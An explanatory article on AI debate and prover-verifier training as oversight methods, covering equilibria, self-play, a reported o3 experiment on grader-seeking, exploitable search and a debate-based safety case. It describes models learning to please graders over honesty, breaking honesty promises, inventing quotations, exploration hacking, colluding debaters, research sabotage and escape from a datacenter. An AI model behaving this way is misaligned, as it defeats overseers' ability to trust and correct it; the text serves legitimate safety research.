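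Scoring can't help when the outcome can never be observed, such as how many people would have died if the city had kept the old limit. In other cases, waiting for the outcome is too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Deciding how much they can infer from those tests about the system's later behavior is itself a fuzzy task.

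## Training in place of optimal play

Even when a question has a definite answer and the judge never errs, the theorems about debate describe debaters who already play well. A developer starts with a language model that doesn't, and changes its weights a little after each batch of verdicts. Whether this ends in honest answers depends on three claims that are easy to merge:

- An honest debater has a strategy that wins.
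- When neither debater can do better by changing strategy, the answers are honest.
- Training brings the debaters to such a point.

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a winning honest strategy exists for debaters with unlimited computing power, and doubly-efficient debate extends this result to debaters with limited power. In Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the second claim holds there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the second claim for one type of equilibrium in prover–estimator debate. Nobody has proved the third claim for large neural networks.

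*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* breaks the third claim down further. Developers would need to show that models of a practical size can play the equilibrium, that training has converged, and that the result is close to the best each debater could do. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence only of convergence. As what it calls weak evidence for the last requirement, the paper notes that algorithms can quickly find such equilibria in games whose strategies fit in a table, though a language model's strategies do not.

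### A game with two hiding places

Suppose Alice drafts a contract with two clauses, and Bob has time to inspect only one. She can draft honestly or hide a flaw in either clause. The table shows Alice's payoff, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

| Alice's draft | Bob inspects the payment clause | Bob inspects the liability clause |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw in the payment clause | −2 | +1 |
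| Flaw in the liability clause | +1 | −2 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If Bob always inspects the same clause, Alice gains by hiding a flaw in the other, and then Bob gains by switching. But if Bob tosses a fair coin to choose the clause, a flaw in either one lowers Alice's score by half a point on average, so she does best to draft honestly. Bob can't improve on the coin toss, because an honest draft gives him nothing to find. Alice is honest in every Nash equilibrium of this game.

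That depends on the penalty. If a discovered flaw lost Alice only one point, lying would earn her zero on average, the same as honesty. No strategy would guarantee her more than honest drafting, but there would also be an equilibrium in which she always lies and picks the clause at random. So even when nobody can beat an honest strategy, the answers at equilibrium may be dishonest.

In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and respond as well as possible. If Alice leads, she drafts honestly because Bob will find any flaw whose location he knows. If Bob leads and must name one clause to check, Alice hides a flaw in the other and gains a point. If he can instead commit to choosing the clause by coin toss, she drafts honestly again. In finite zero-sum games, the order makes no difference as long as both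 players can commit to any random mixture of moves. It can matter when their strategies are limited, as a neural network's are.

In prover–estimator debate, Alice must commit to her strategy before Bob chooses his, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's winning strategy against a lying Alice by running hers many times. They prove that in every approximate equilibrium in which Alice commits first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that she nearly always has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer.

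"Approximate" here means that each debater's average score is within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best it could achieve. With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 1%, that margin is about 0.00004 points, while the last round alone can change a score by up to a full point. A developer who wants correct answers on 95% of questions would have to train both debaters to that precision.

### Who commits first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier is also a neural network that has to learn its task. It is rewarded for giving the right answer, and the single prover is rewarded for getting it to say yes, whether or not yes is right. The paper compares eight orders in which the verifier commits to its strategy, the prover commits to its own, and the question appears, and it shows that the order can matter a great deal.

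| Order | Number of orders | What the equilibria look like |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before the question appears | 2 | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol |
| Both commit at the same time, then the question appears | 1 | Complete and sound protocols are equilibria, but so are useless ones |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | 1 | The prover's messages carry no information |
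| The question appears before the verifier commits | 4 | The verifier outputs the right answer to that one question and learns no method |

The prover-first case is the least obvious. Suppose half of the numbers in the game are composite, and the prover argues that each one is. If it commits to sending a factor whenever there is one, the verifier learns to say yes when it receives a factor and to confidently reject the primes. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to yes, so each confident rejection adds a large loss. If the prover always sends noise, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of 50%, so the prover loses only about 0.69 per question, which is less than it would lose on average by sending factors.

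If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can choose to accept only numbers that divide the one in question. The prover's best response is then to send true factors where they exist. If both commit at the same time, they may still find this protocol, but the prover may instead send noise while the verifier ignores it, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

This result is consistent with the prover–estimator theorem, where the prover has to lead, because that order concerns only the two debaters. The judge and the scoring rules are fixed before either debater starts to learn, so whoever decides the outcome has already committed.

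The 2021 experiments are mainly of historical interest because the tasks were small. In one task, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of squares with a red or blue plus sign somewhere in it. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. High accuracy would not have proved much, since the verifier might have picked up on an accidental pattern in the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, then used an optimizer to search directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 100% against the stronger prover and 99% against the optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero on both tests.

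Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem behind this work needs restrictions that weaken the protocol. Without them, an equilibrium led by the verifier may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They restored the correspondence by allowing several rounds of messages and scoring the players on the worst question instead of the average one.

Training that minimizes average error can select a verifier that is not complete and sound. Suppose one verifier is right on 999 of 1,000 questions and always wrong on the last, while another has a 10% chance of error on every question. Only the second is complete and sound, because repetition can remove its errors. Training selects the first because its average error rate is a hundred times lower.

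Nobody can compute the worst case from a finite set of examples unless the problem is fairly regular. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for questions on which the verifier fails. The adversary must be able to produce any possible question, along with its right answer.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Knowing that an equilibrium is honest doesn't tell a developer how to reach it. In self-play, each debater usually trains against the current version of the other. Suppose that in the contract game each player switches to its best response in turn:

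1. Bob inspects the payment clause, so Alice hides a flaw in the liability clause.
2. Bob switches to the liability clause, so Alice moves the flaw to the payment clause.
3. Bob switches back to the payment clause, and the cycle starts again.

Alice never drafts honestly, although honesty is her only equilibrium strategy. Lying always earns her a higher reward when she can predict Bob's next inspection.

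Gradient-based training makes small changes instead of complete switches, but it can cycle too. Take an Alice who always lies and learns only where to put the flaw. Let x be how much more often she chooses the payment clause than the liability clause, and let y be how much more often Bob inspects the liability clause than the payment clause. Her average payoff is 1.5xy − 0.5. She raises it by moving x in the direction of y, and Bob lowers it by moving y in the direction opposite to x. If both update at once, with steps a tenth the size of the other's value, then

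x becomes x + 0.1y, and y becomes y − 0.1x.

The balanced point is x = y = 0, where both players choose at random. Each update increases x² + y² by 1%, so the players spiral outward. Their distance from the balanced point doubles about every 140 updates until one of them reaches a limit. If they take turns updating, they circle the point without getting closer. Anil and colleagues did prove that gradient descent converges to a good protocol when both players learn at the same time, but their proof is for a game with a one-bit question and a prover that cannot forge a proof.

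One remedy is for each player to respond to the opponent's whole record instead of its latest move. Once Bob has inspected both clauses equally often, Alice would lose half a point on average against that record by putting a flaw in either one, so she drafts honestly. A theorem from 1951 shows that if both players always respond this way in a finite zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium. In the contract game, the share of dishonest drafts shrinks toward zero.

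A debate has far more than three possible moves. Chen, Chen and colleagues let N be the number of texts a debater could produce in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023). For texts of 1,000 bits, about two lines of English, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over T debates by using the single best text every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per debate goes to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

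No algorithm can go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, so the paper assumes an oracle that finds the best response to the opponent's record in one step. Even with this oracle, an efficient algorithm may still have regret of order √N, or 2⁵⁰⁰. If the oracle adds random noise to the value of each text before it picks the best one, regret falls to order √(T ln N), by an older theorem that Chen and colleagues extend to games that are not zero-sum. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 0.026 per debate after a million debates. Noise helps because an opponent can exploit a player whose next move it can predict, as Alice exploited Bob.

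The result supports the idea that learning to debate need not take time proportional to the number of possible texts. But it assumes an oracle that can find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts against every past opponent, which is about as hard as the problem that training is supposed to solve. The guarantee also covers average play, while developers normally keep the final version of a model. To use the guarantee, they would have to save the earlier versions and pick one at random for each question.

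In the paper's experiment, GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge without any training, so the experiment did not test learning. On 100 reading-comprehension questions, adding noise to the judge's feedback and randomness to the debaters' replies made the judge choose the right answer more often. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed) and came from the best of three variants.

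### Training against a small verifier

The largest early experiment with a trained prover and a trained verifier comes from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility. Their training alternated between two phases:

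1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger prover learned to convince that verifier. Half the time its instructions told it to be helpful, and it earned rewards for correct, convincing solutions. The other half told it to be sneaky, and it earned rewards for incorrect, convincing ones.

Each round restarted from the same initial models. Only the verifier's training data changed, growing to include solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The verifier therefore learned from all past attacks, not just the latest, which is the same remedy as in the contract game.

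The researchers stopped a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The verifier therefore lost every round that ended this way, but in later rounds the prover needed more training to beat it. When the researchers trained separate attackers, verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The verifier became harder to fool, but this falls short of soundness, which requires that no prover of the same kind can fool it.

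Training worked with verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size, measured in computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, plans to have a model supervise a copy of itself are less likely to work.

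The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only for correct answers became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. A prover trained against the verifier solved many more problems than it had at the start, and its solutions were still as easy to judge. It solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Sneaky solutions also became harder for the contractors to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

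The researchers used known correct answers in both phases. The paper leaves tasks without known answers to future work. It also states that neural networks are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

Self-play debate training does not need correct answers, because the judge's verdict is the reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters this way in 2024 on questions about stories, and according to Hammond and Adam-Day, the training made the debaters use more quotations, which a judge can check. In more recent attempts, Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to exploit its judge when there was no length limit, and Guan and Hou's prover learned almost nothing. A theorem about optimal play does not apply to either the critic or the prover.

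### Strategies that training never tries

A strategy is in equilibrium only if no alternative would do better, but reinforcement learning compares it only with the alternatives the model tries. Suppose Bob has a rebuttal that would defeat one of Alice's misleading arguments, but he would produce it in only one debate in a million. In a run of 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never produces it, in which case training never rewards it. The scores level off, and the run looks as if it had reached equilibrium.

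More training can fix bad luck of this kind. It may not help if a model avoids certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which researchers call exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, and calls the lack of a reliable method for getting that evidence a major gap. It suggests, among other things, sampling many answers from a model that developers trust to see how much reward a wider search would find. Developers will probably also need methods for examining the model's internals.

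A debater can also learn habits that work only against the opponent it trained with. In his August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gives the example of a system trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength at the board game Go. It quickly learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against beginners.

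Self-play is supposed to prevent this by improving both debaters together, but they can share a weakness. Irving, for example, sees today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. If Bob loses track of the argument on the third turn, Alice doesn't need an argument that would survive a fourth, and she might learn to make her arguments long instead.

Irving also distinguishes two ways training could go wrong in the long run. Some algorithms may have no good equilibrium, so more training makes the model worse wherever it starts. Others may have a good and a bad one, and the result depends on how close the model is to the good one at the beginning. In the second case, a developer could succeed by training honest habits into the model before the debates start. A theorem about equilibria alone can't establish which one training will reach.

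Even if training reaches the right equilibrium, the guarantee holds only for the distribution of questions used in training. Suppose Alice is right about 95% of the training contracts, and the 5% she gets wrong are all the international ones. A company where half the contracts are international would then get wrong answers half the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some averaging of this kind is unavoidable in their setting, but proving it remains an open problem.

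### Reading success from the score

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer these worries by arguing that developers can tell whether training has worked by comparing Alice's average score with a score known in advance. In the corrected version of their theorem, an honest Alice with stable arguments can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points per debate, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she is right only half the time, a suitable Bob can hold her to about half of that.

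A score below the threshold is a reliable warning. Honesty would earn at least that much against any Bob, so Alice must be lying, playing badly or using arguments less stable than the developers assumed. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the prover's average score was mostly negative, so this check would have correctly detected a failure.

A score above the threshold is harder to interpret. By the theorem, for every lying Alice there is some Bob who keeps her score down, but training may not have produced that Bob. Against a weak Bob, Alice can exceed the threshold by lying. The score therefore shows success only if Bob is close to the best possible response, and developers wanted the score to help them find out whether he is.

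Developers can make this more likely in two ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Developers can also freeze Alice at the end and train Bob further, much as Anil and colleagues did with their frozen verifier. If her score falls sharply, Bob was too weak before. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of success, but Bob may still have missed a rebuttal.

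The check also assumes that the judge decides the last round correctly. If the judge shares a misconception with Alice, she can earn a full honest score for wrong answers.

Finally, developers have to measure small scores precisely. Suppose scores in single debates have a standard deviation of 0.5. Developers would then need about 250,000 debates to distinguish an Alice who is always right from one who is right half the time, and about 25 million to distinguish her from one who is right 95% of the time. They would need fewer if scores varied less, but the number of debates grows with the square of ρᵈ⁺¹, so a less stable argument or a few more rounds can make the check impractical.

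### Learning to please the grader

A high score also does not show why a model behaves well. The model may be honest, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model behave alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

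Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with its supervisor.

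| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. If the late version had been tested only with a grader that rewards honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the size of the trend varied. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they show that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency without anyone rewarding it directly.

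The mechanism can be simple. Suppose half of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half succeed 40% of the time. If training reinforces answers in proportion to their success, the first kind makes up 60% of answers after one update, 69% after two and 98% after ten. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population, gives the size of the first step:

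change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success = 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In its toy model, the reward does not depend on the trait, but training still makes the trait more common if it is positively correlated with good answers and less common if the correlation is negative.

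Højmark and colleagues doubt that training on more varied cases, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, is enough here. They argue that a model which predicts the grader correctly would also score well on the new cases. Variety may even make the problem worse, because a trick that works in one of 100 training environments is rewarded only there, while trying to work out what the grader will reward can help in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it is rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) makes a similar prediction for training with a fixed amount of computing power.

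In debate, developers need a wide range of training questions because the guarantee covers only the kinds of questions they train on. But if these predictions are right, the same range favors a debater that studies the judge over one that has learned to answer honestly. The formal models can't represent this difference because every debater in them aims only to win.

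## What a correct verdict leaves open

Suppose training succeeds and every verdict is right. The overseers then know that each answer is acceptable, but they also care about how the system behaves. When a task has many acceptable answers, the verdict on one doesn't show why the system chose it over the others.

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a module that stores customer records, and ten designs would meet every requirement. One of them keeps an extra copy of each record on a shared server. An agent with no other aim might pick this design one time in ten, while an agent trying to secure easy access to the company's data for later could pick it every time. Over 1,000 similar tasks, the first agent would produce about 100 modules with extra copies and the second would produce 1,000, but the verdict that each module meets its requirements would be correct in both cases. The company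 would notice the pattern if it counted the copies, but it would first have to know which of the many features to count.

UK AISI's alignment team named this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). The paper's main example is an assistant that recommends sensible experiments but never mentions something the researchers have overlooked. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected in the comments that ordinary training could deal with this case, because telling the researchers what they missed is better advice and people comparing the two answers would reward it. He considers the central case to be an answer that does well on everything people can check while subtly serving another aim. The team replied that people may also miss a plan spread over many steps if nobody sees all the steps together.

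Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) proved in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a formal debate protocol can leave a debater similarly free to pursue another aim with little effect on the verdict.

### Making the choice unpredictable

If the agent chose at random among the acceptable designs, it could not favor the one with the extra copies. Developers can reward randomness in training, but the agent could earn that reward by varying choices that don't matter, such as variable names, and still pick the same design every time.

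Theorists often enforce randomness with a hash function, accepting only outputs whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros. With 20 zeros, the agent would need about a million attempts to find an acceptable program. The alignment team expects that using up all the free choices in a long program could require thousands of zeros, which would take more attempts than any computer could make.

The team proposes a game instead:

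1. Bob secretly writes a rule that forbids some outputs.
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule allows her output, she wins.
4. If the rule forbids it, Bob wins only if he can produce an allowed output that does the task about as well.

With ten equally good designs, Bob does best to allow only one. If Alice always builds the design with the extra copies, he allows a different one and wins every time. If she chooses uniformly at random, she wins one time in ten whichever design he allows, and no other strategy guarantees her more. In equilibrium, therefore, a hidden aim does not influence her choice.

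Bob could keep the game manageable by writing his rules as short prompts, such as "the solution must draw on this paper". No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so differences of that kind would not affect the game.

The guarantee is only that at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless, and the team assumes that near every harmful output there is a harmless one that scores about as well. This could be enough to stop a plan with many parts. If a plan needs the same weakness in 20 modules, and each module independently has a 50% chance of containing it, the plan succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if one weak module out of 20 is enough, the plan almost always succeeds.

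Greenblatt argued that the game could even make a well-behaved Alice worse. If she always avoids harmful outputs, Bob can predict this and beat her by forbidding the harmless ones. The team replied that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety. But it conceded that keeping the total probability of harmful outputs low would require a much stronger assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden weaknesses in code.

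Greenblatt prefers to train a model to imitate how skilled people would continue the agent's half-finished work, and to penalize the agent for departing from that. This discourages strange choices directly, but it needs a steady supply of skilled people and may limit the agent to what those people could do. The team agreed that comparing the methods directly would be valuable. It also suggested training a model to write vulnerable code and then checking whether the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal.

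### Debaters who want something besides winning

The debate theorems assume that one debater's gain is the other's loss. A scoring rule can ensure this for points. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob, and whenever the judge gave Alice r points, Bob got 1 − r. Under this rule, two copies of a model can't raise their joint score by cooperating, because it is always 1.

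The scoring rule doesn't control what else the debaters value. Suppose the winner gains one point, the loser loses one, and both debaters value keeping a flaw in Alice's code hidden as much as three points. If Bob exposes the flaw, he gets 1. If he keeps quiet, he loses the debate but gets −1 + 3 = 2, and Alice gets 1 + 3 = 4. Both prefer his silence, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share such an aim.

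UK AISI answered this worry in the comments on its debate-based safety case. Training reinforces whatever earns points, regardless of what the debaters value. Bob scores two points more for exposing the flaw than for keeping quiet, so training should teach him to expose it unless he avoids trying to. Developers can't yet rule out this kind of avoidance, which is called exploration hacking.

Some readers feared that the debaters would also collude with the AI model that stands in for the human judge. UK AISI replied that this model could be much less capable than the debaters, and perhaps unable to collude.

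To test whether training overrides a bad aim, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first and sometimes revealed it with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, Alice ignored the instruction and reached a peak accuracy similar to that of a normally instructed Alice. With a weakened judge, a Bob instructed to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge accepted them, but Alice's accuracy still improved. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because they put the bad aim in a prompt instead of training it into the model.

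Even without such instructions, Bob often made up quotations when he faced the weakened judge. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accused him of misconduct. That extra round also raised her accuracy, so rising accuracy is poor evidence that the debaters argue honestly.

Copies of one model also share knowledge, which may make their debates less useful. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for this in a simple model. Let K be the quality, from 0 to 1, that the better debater can reach alone, and let η measure the value of what only the other debater knows. Debate then improves quality by

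√(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.8, the improvement is zero for η = 0, about 0.006 for η = 0.1 and 0.2 for η = 0.6. However, the model has no fallible judge, so it leaves out the benefit of a critic pointing out mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy even though the debaters had identical weights.

Developers could use two different models, which are less likely to share aims and blind spots. But one will probably be stronger, and a strong Alice may tell lies that a weaker Bob can't refute. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics sometimes helped without such training, but nobody had trained the other debaters to exploit the critics' weaknesses.

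Other researchers would drop the zero-sum rule. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes debaters who faked evidence, sounded overconfident or copied each other's arguments. It proposes a collaborative game in which both debaters supply missing evidence and point out weaknesses on both sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* borrows methods from human mediators.

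Cooperation can help when the best answer combines what two models know. In one of Young's examples, each debater receives a bonus for arguing only its own side. If the combined answer is worth 1 and the best answer without cooperation is worth 0.7, the debaters stop cooperating once the bonus exceeds 0.3. But the theory behind the collaborative game assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, and overseers who could assume that would need debate much less. If the debaters prefer a lie, a shared reward gives neither a reason to expose it.

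### A safety case with four claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to a datacenter with no outside connection. The agent works there for about 12 hours and sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. The developers then reset the datacenter. They ask only about AI research and avoid questions that involve value judgments.

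The agent could cause harm by sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in its output or escaping from the datacenter. The sketch covers only research sabotage, such as faking data, in detail. A second copy of the system advises the developers directly. It can't run code but might manipulate them, so its safety needs a separate argument.

The case rests on four claims, which need different kinds of support:

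| Claim | What a proof could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power can play one | Training has found it, and the debaters have not avoided better strategies |
| 2. In such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong on only a small share of questions | Its answers nearly match those of a full debate in which judges assess every branch | The full debate gives true answers despite the judges' errors |
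| 3. The error rate stays low after deployment | Continued training limits the total loss if no single decision matters much | Developers retrain often enough and update every copy |
| 4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | How likely a given number of errors is, if their rate is known | How many bad actions sabotage takes, and whether the safeguards hold |

A complexity theorist can support parts of the first two claims. The bound in the third comes from learning theory, and the fourth depends mostly on security. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the approach as a middle ground between testing, which can't cover every case, and proving that a model never writes unsafe code, which seems out of reach. Researchers can try to prove that every equilibrium is honest and then gather evidence that training has reached one.

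UK AISI does not consider the argument strong with current techniques. Greenblatt thinks most of the difficulty is hidden in the first claim. To show that a model withholds nothing, developers would need a way to make it reveal any checkable information it has, such as a password. Greenblatt thinks this is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Other UK AISI researchers have looked for sabotage directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. This is useful evidence about those models, but stronger ones have since replaced them.

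### Why training has to continue

An equilibrium reached in training is weak evidence of how the agent will handle unfamiliar questions in use. The agent might also behave well only while it expects its developers to correct it. In the sketch, the debates therefore continue after deployment. Debaters argue about each of the agent's actions, for example whether it is the right next step in an experiment, and developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts.

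The idea comes from *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021). When the questions change, a system may do badly for a while, but it adapts if developers keep training it on the new ones. If no single decision matters much, its mistakes while adapting do little total harm.

Let h be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to h · k · √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the agent learns. For k = 10, ignoring the constant factor, that average is at most 0.1h over 10,000 decisions and 0.01h over a million.

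Debate doesn't provide a perfect signal. If it leaves a 1% error rate that further training can't remove, the bound gains a constant term of 0.01h per decision. This may be acceptable if h is an hour of wasted work. If h is the loss of the company, an average is meaningless, because the company would not survive to benefit from the next update.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every possible behavior, on the assumption that any mistake is recoverable. They instead treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs rather than adding them. They also let the agent ask a mentor for help a limited number of times.

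### Ten errors in a thousand decisions

An agent with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors in 1,000 decisions. If each error wastes an hour, the company loses ten hours, which is a small loss in exchange for 990 correct decisions. If any error is fatal, the chance of getting through all 1,000 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

Many settings lie between these extremes. The sketch assumes that sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions in one run and, as a precaution, counts every error as the most damaging one an adversary could have chosen. The table shows the chance that a run of 1,000 actions contains at least that many errors, if errors occur independently at a rate of 1%.

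| Bad actions that sabotage requires | Chance that one run contains that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99.99% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 30 | about 1 in 5 million |

The same error rate is therefore almost harmless or almost certainly disastrous, depending on the setting. These figures also depend on errors being independent. A 1% average could equally come from 99 flawless runs and one in which all 1,000 actions are bad. An agent that deliberately saved its errors for one run would behave more like this, and retraining might come too late to stop it.

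The sketch also requires the finished paper to pass several debates in a row. If a false paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, only about one false paper in 400 passes five. But if an accurate paper has a 90% chance of passing each debate, only 59% of accurate papers pass all five. Systematic errors by the judge would let more false papers through.

A debate about whether a paper contains false claims can miss that the paper is accurate but misleading. Over many runs, an agent could use such papers to steer the company's research, much as the coding agent could keep choosing the same design. Resetting the datacenter makes it harder to coordinate across runs because the agent can't leave itself notes. But copies of the same model may make the same choice without communicating, and the agent might interfere with the reset.

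In the comments, UK AISI called the fourth claim the weakest part of the case. The agent could tamper with its continued training, or the system could persuade staff to relax the rules. A commenter doubted that much time will pass between AI capable enough to help with this research and AI far too capable to contain. UK AISI was more optimistic that other safeguards could hold long enough to make debate useful.

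When a single action can be fatal, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining happens only after the agent has acted. UK AISI hopes to apply similar training to proposed actions before the agent carries them out, and to reduce the risk further by generating many proposals. It expects this to only partly repair the fourth claim.

To keep the chance of any fatal error in 1,000 independent decisions below 1%, the error rate per decision has to be about one in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate in the example. To confirm this by testing, with 95% confidence, developers would need about 300,000 representative decisions without an error, and they would have to know the right answer to each.
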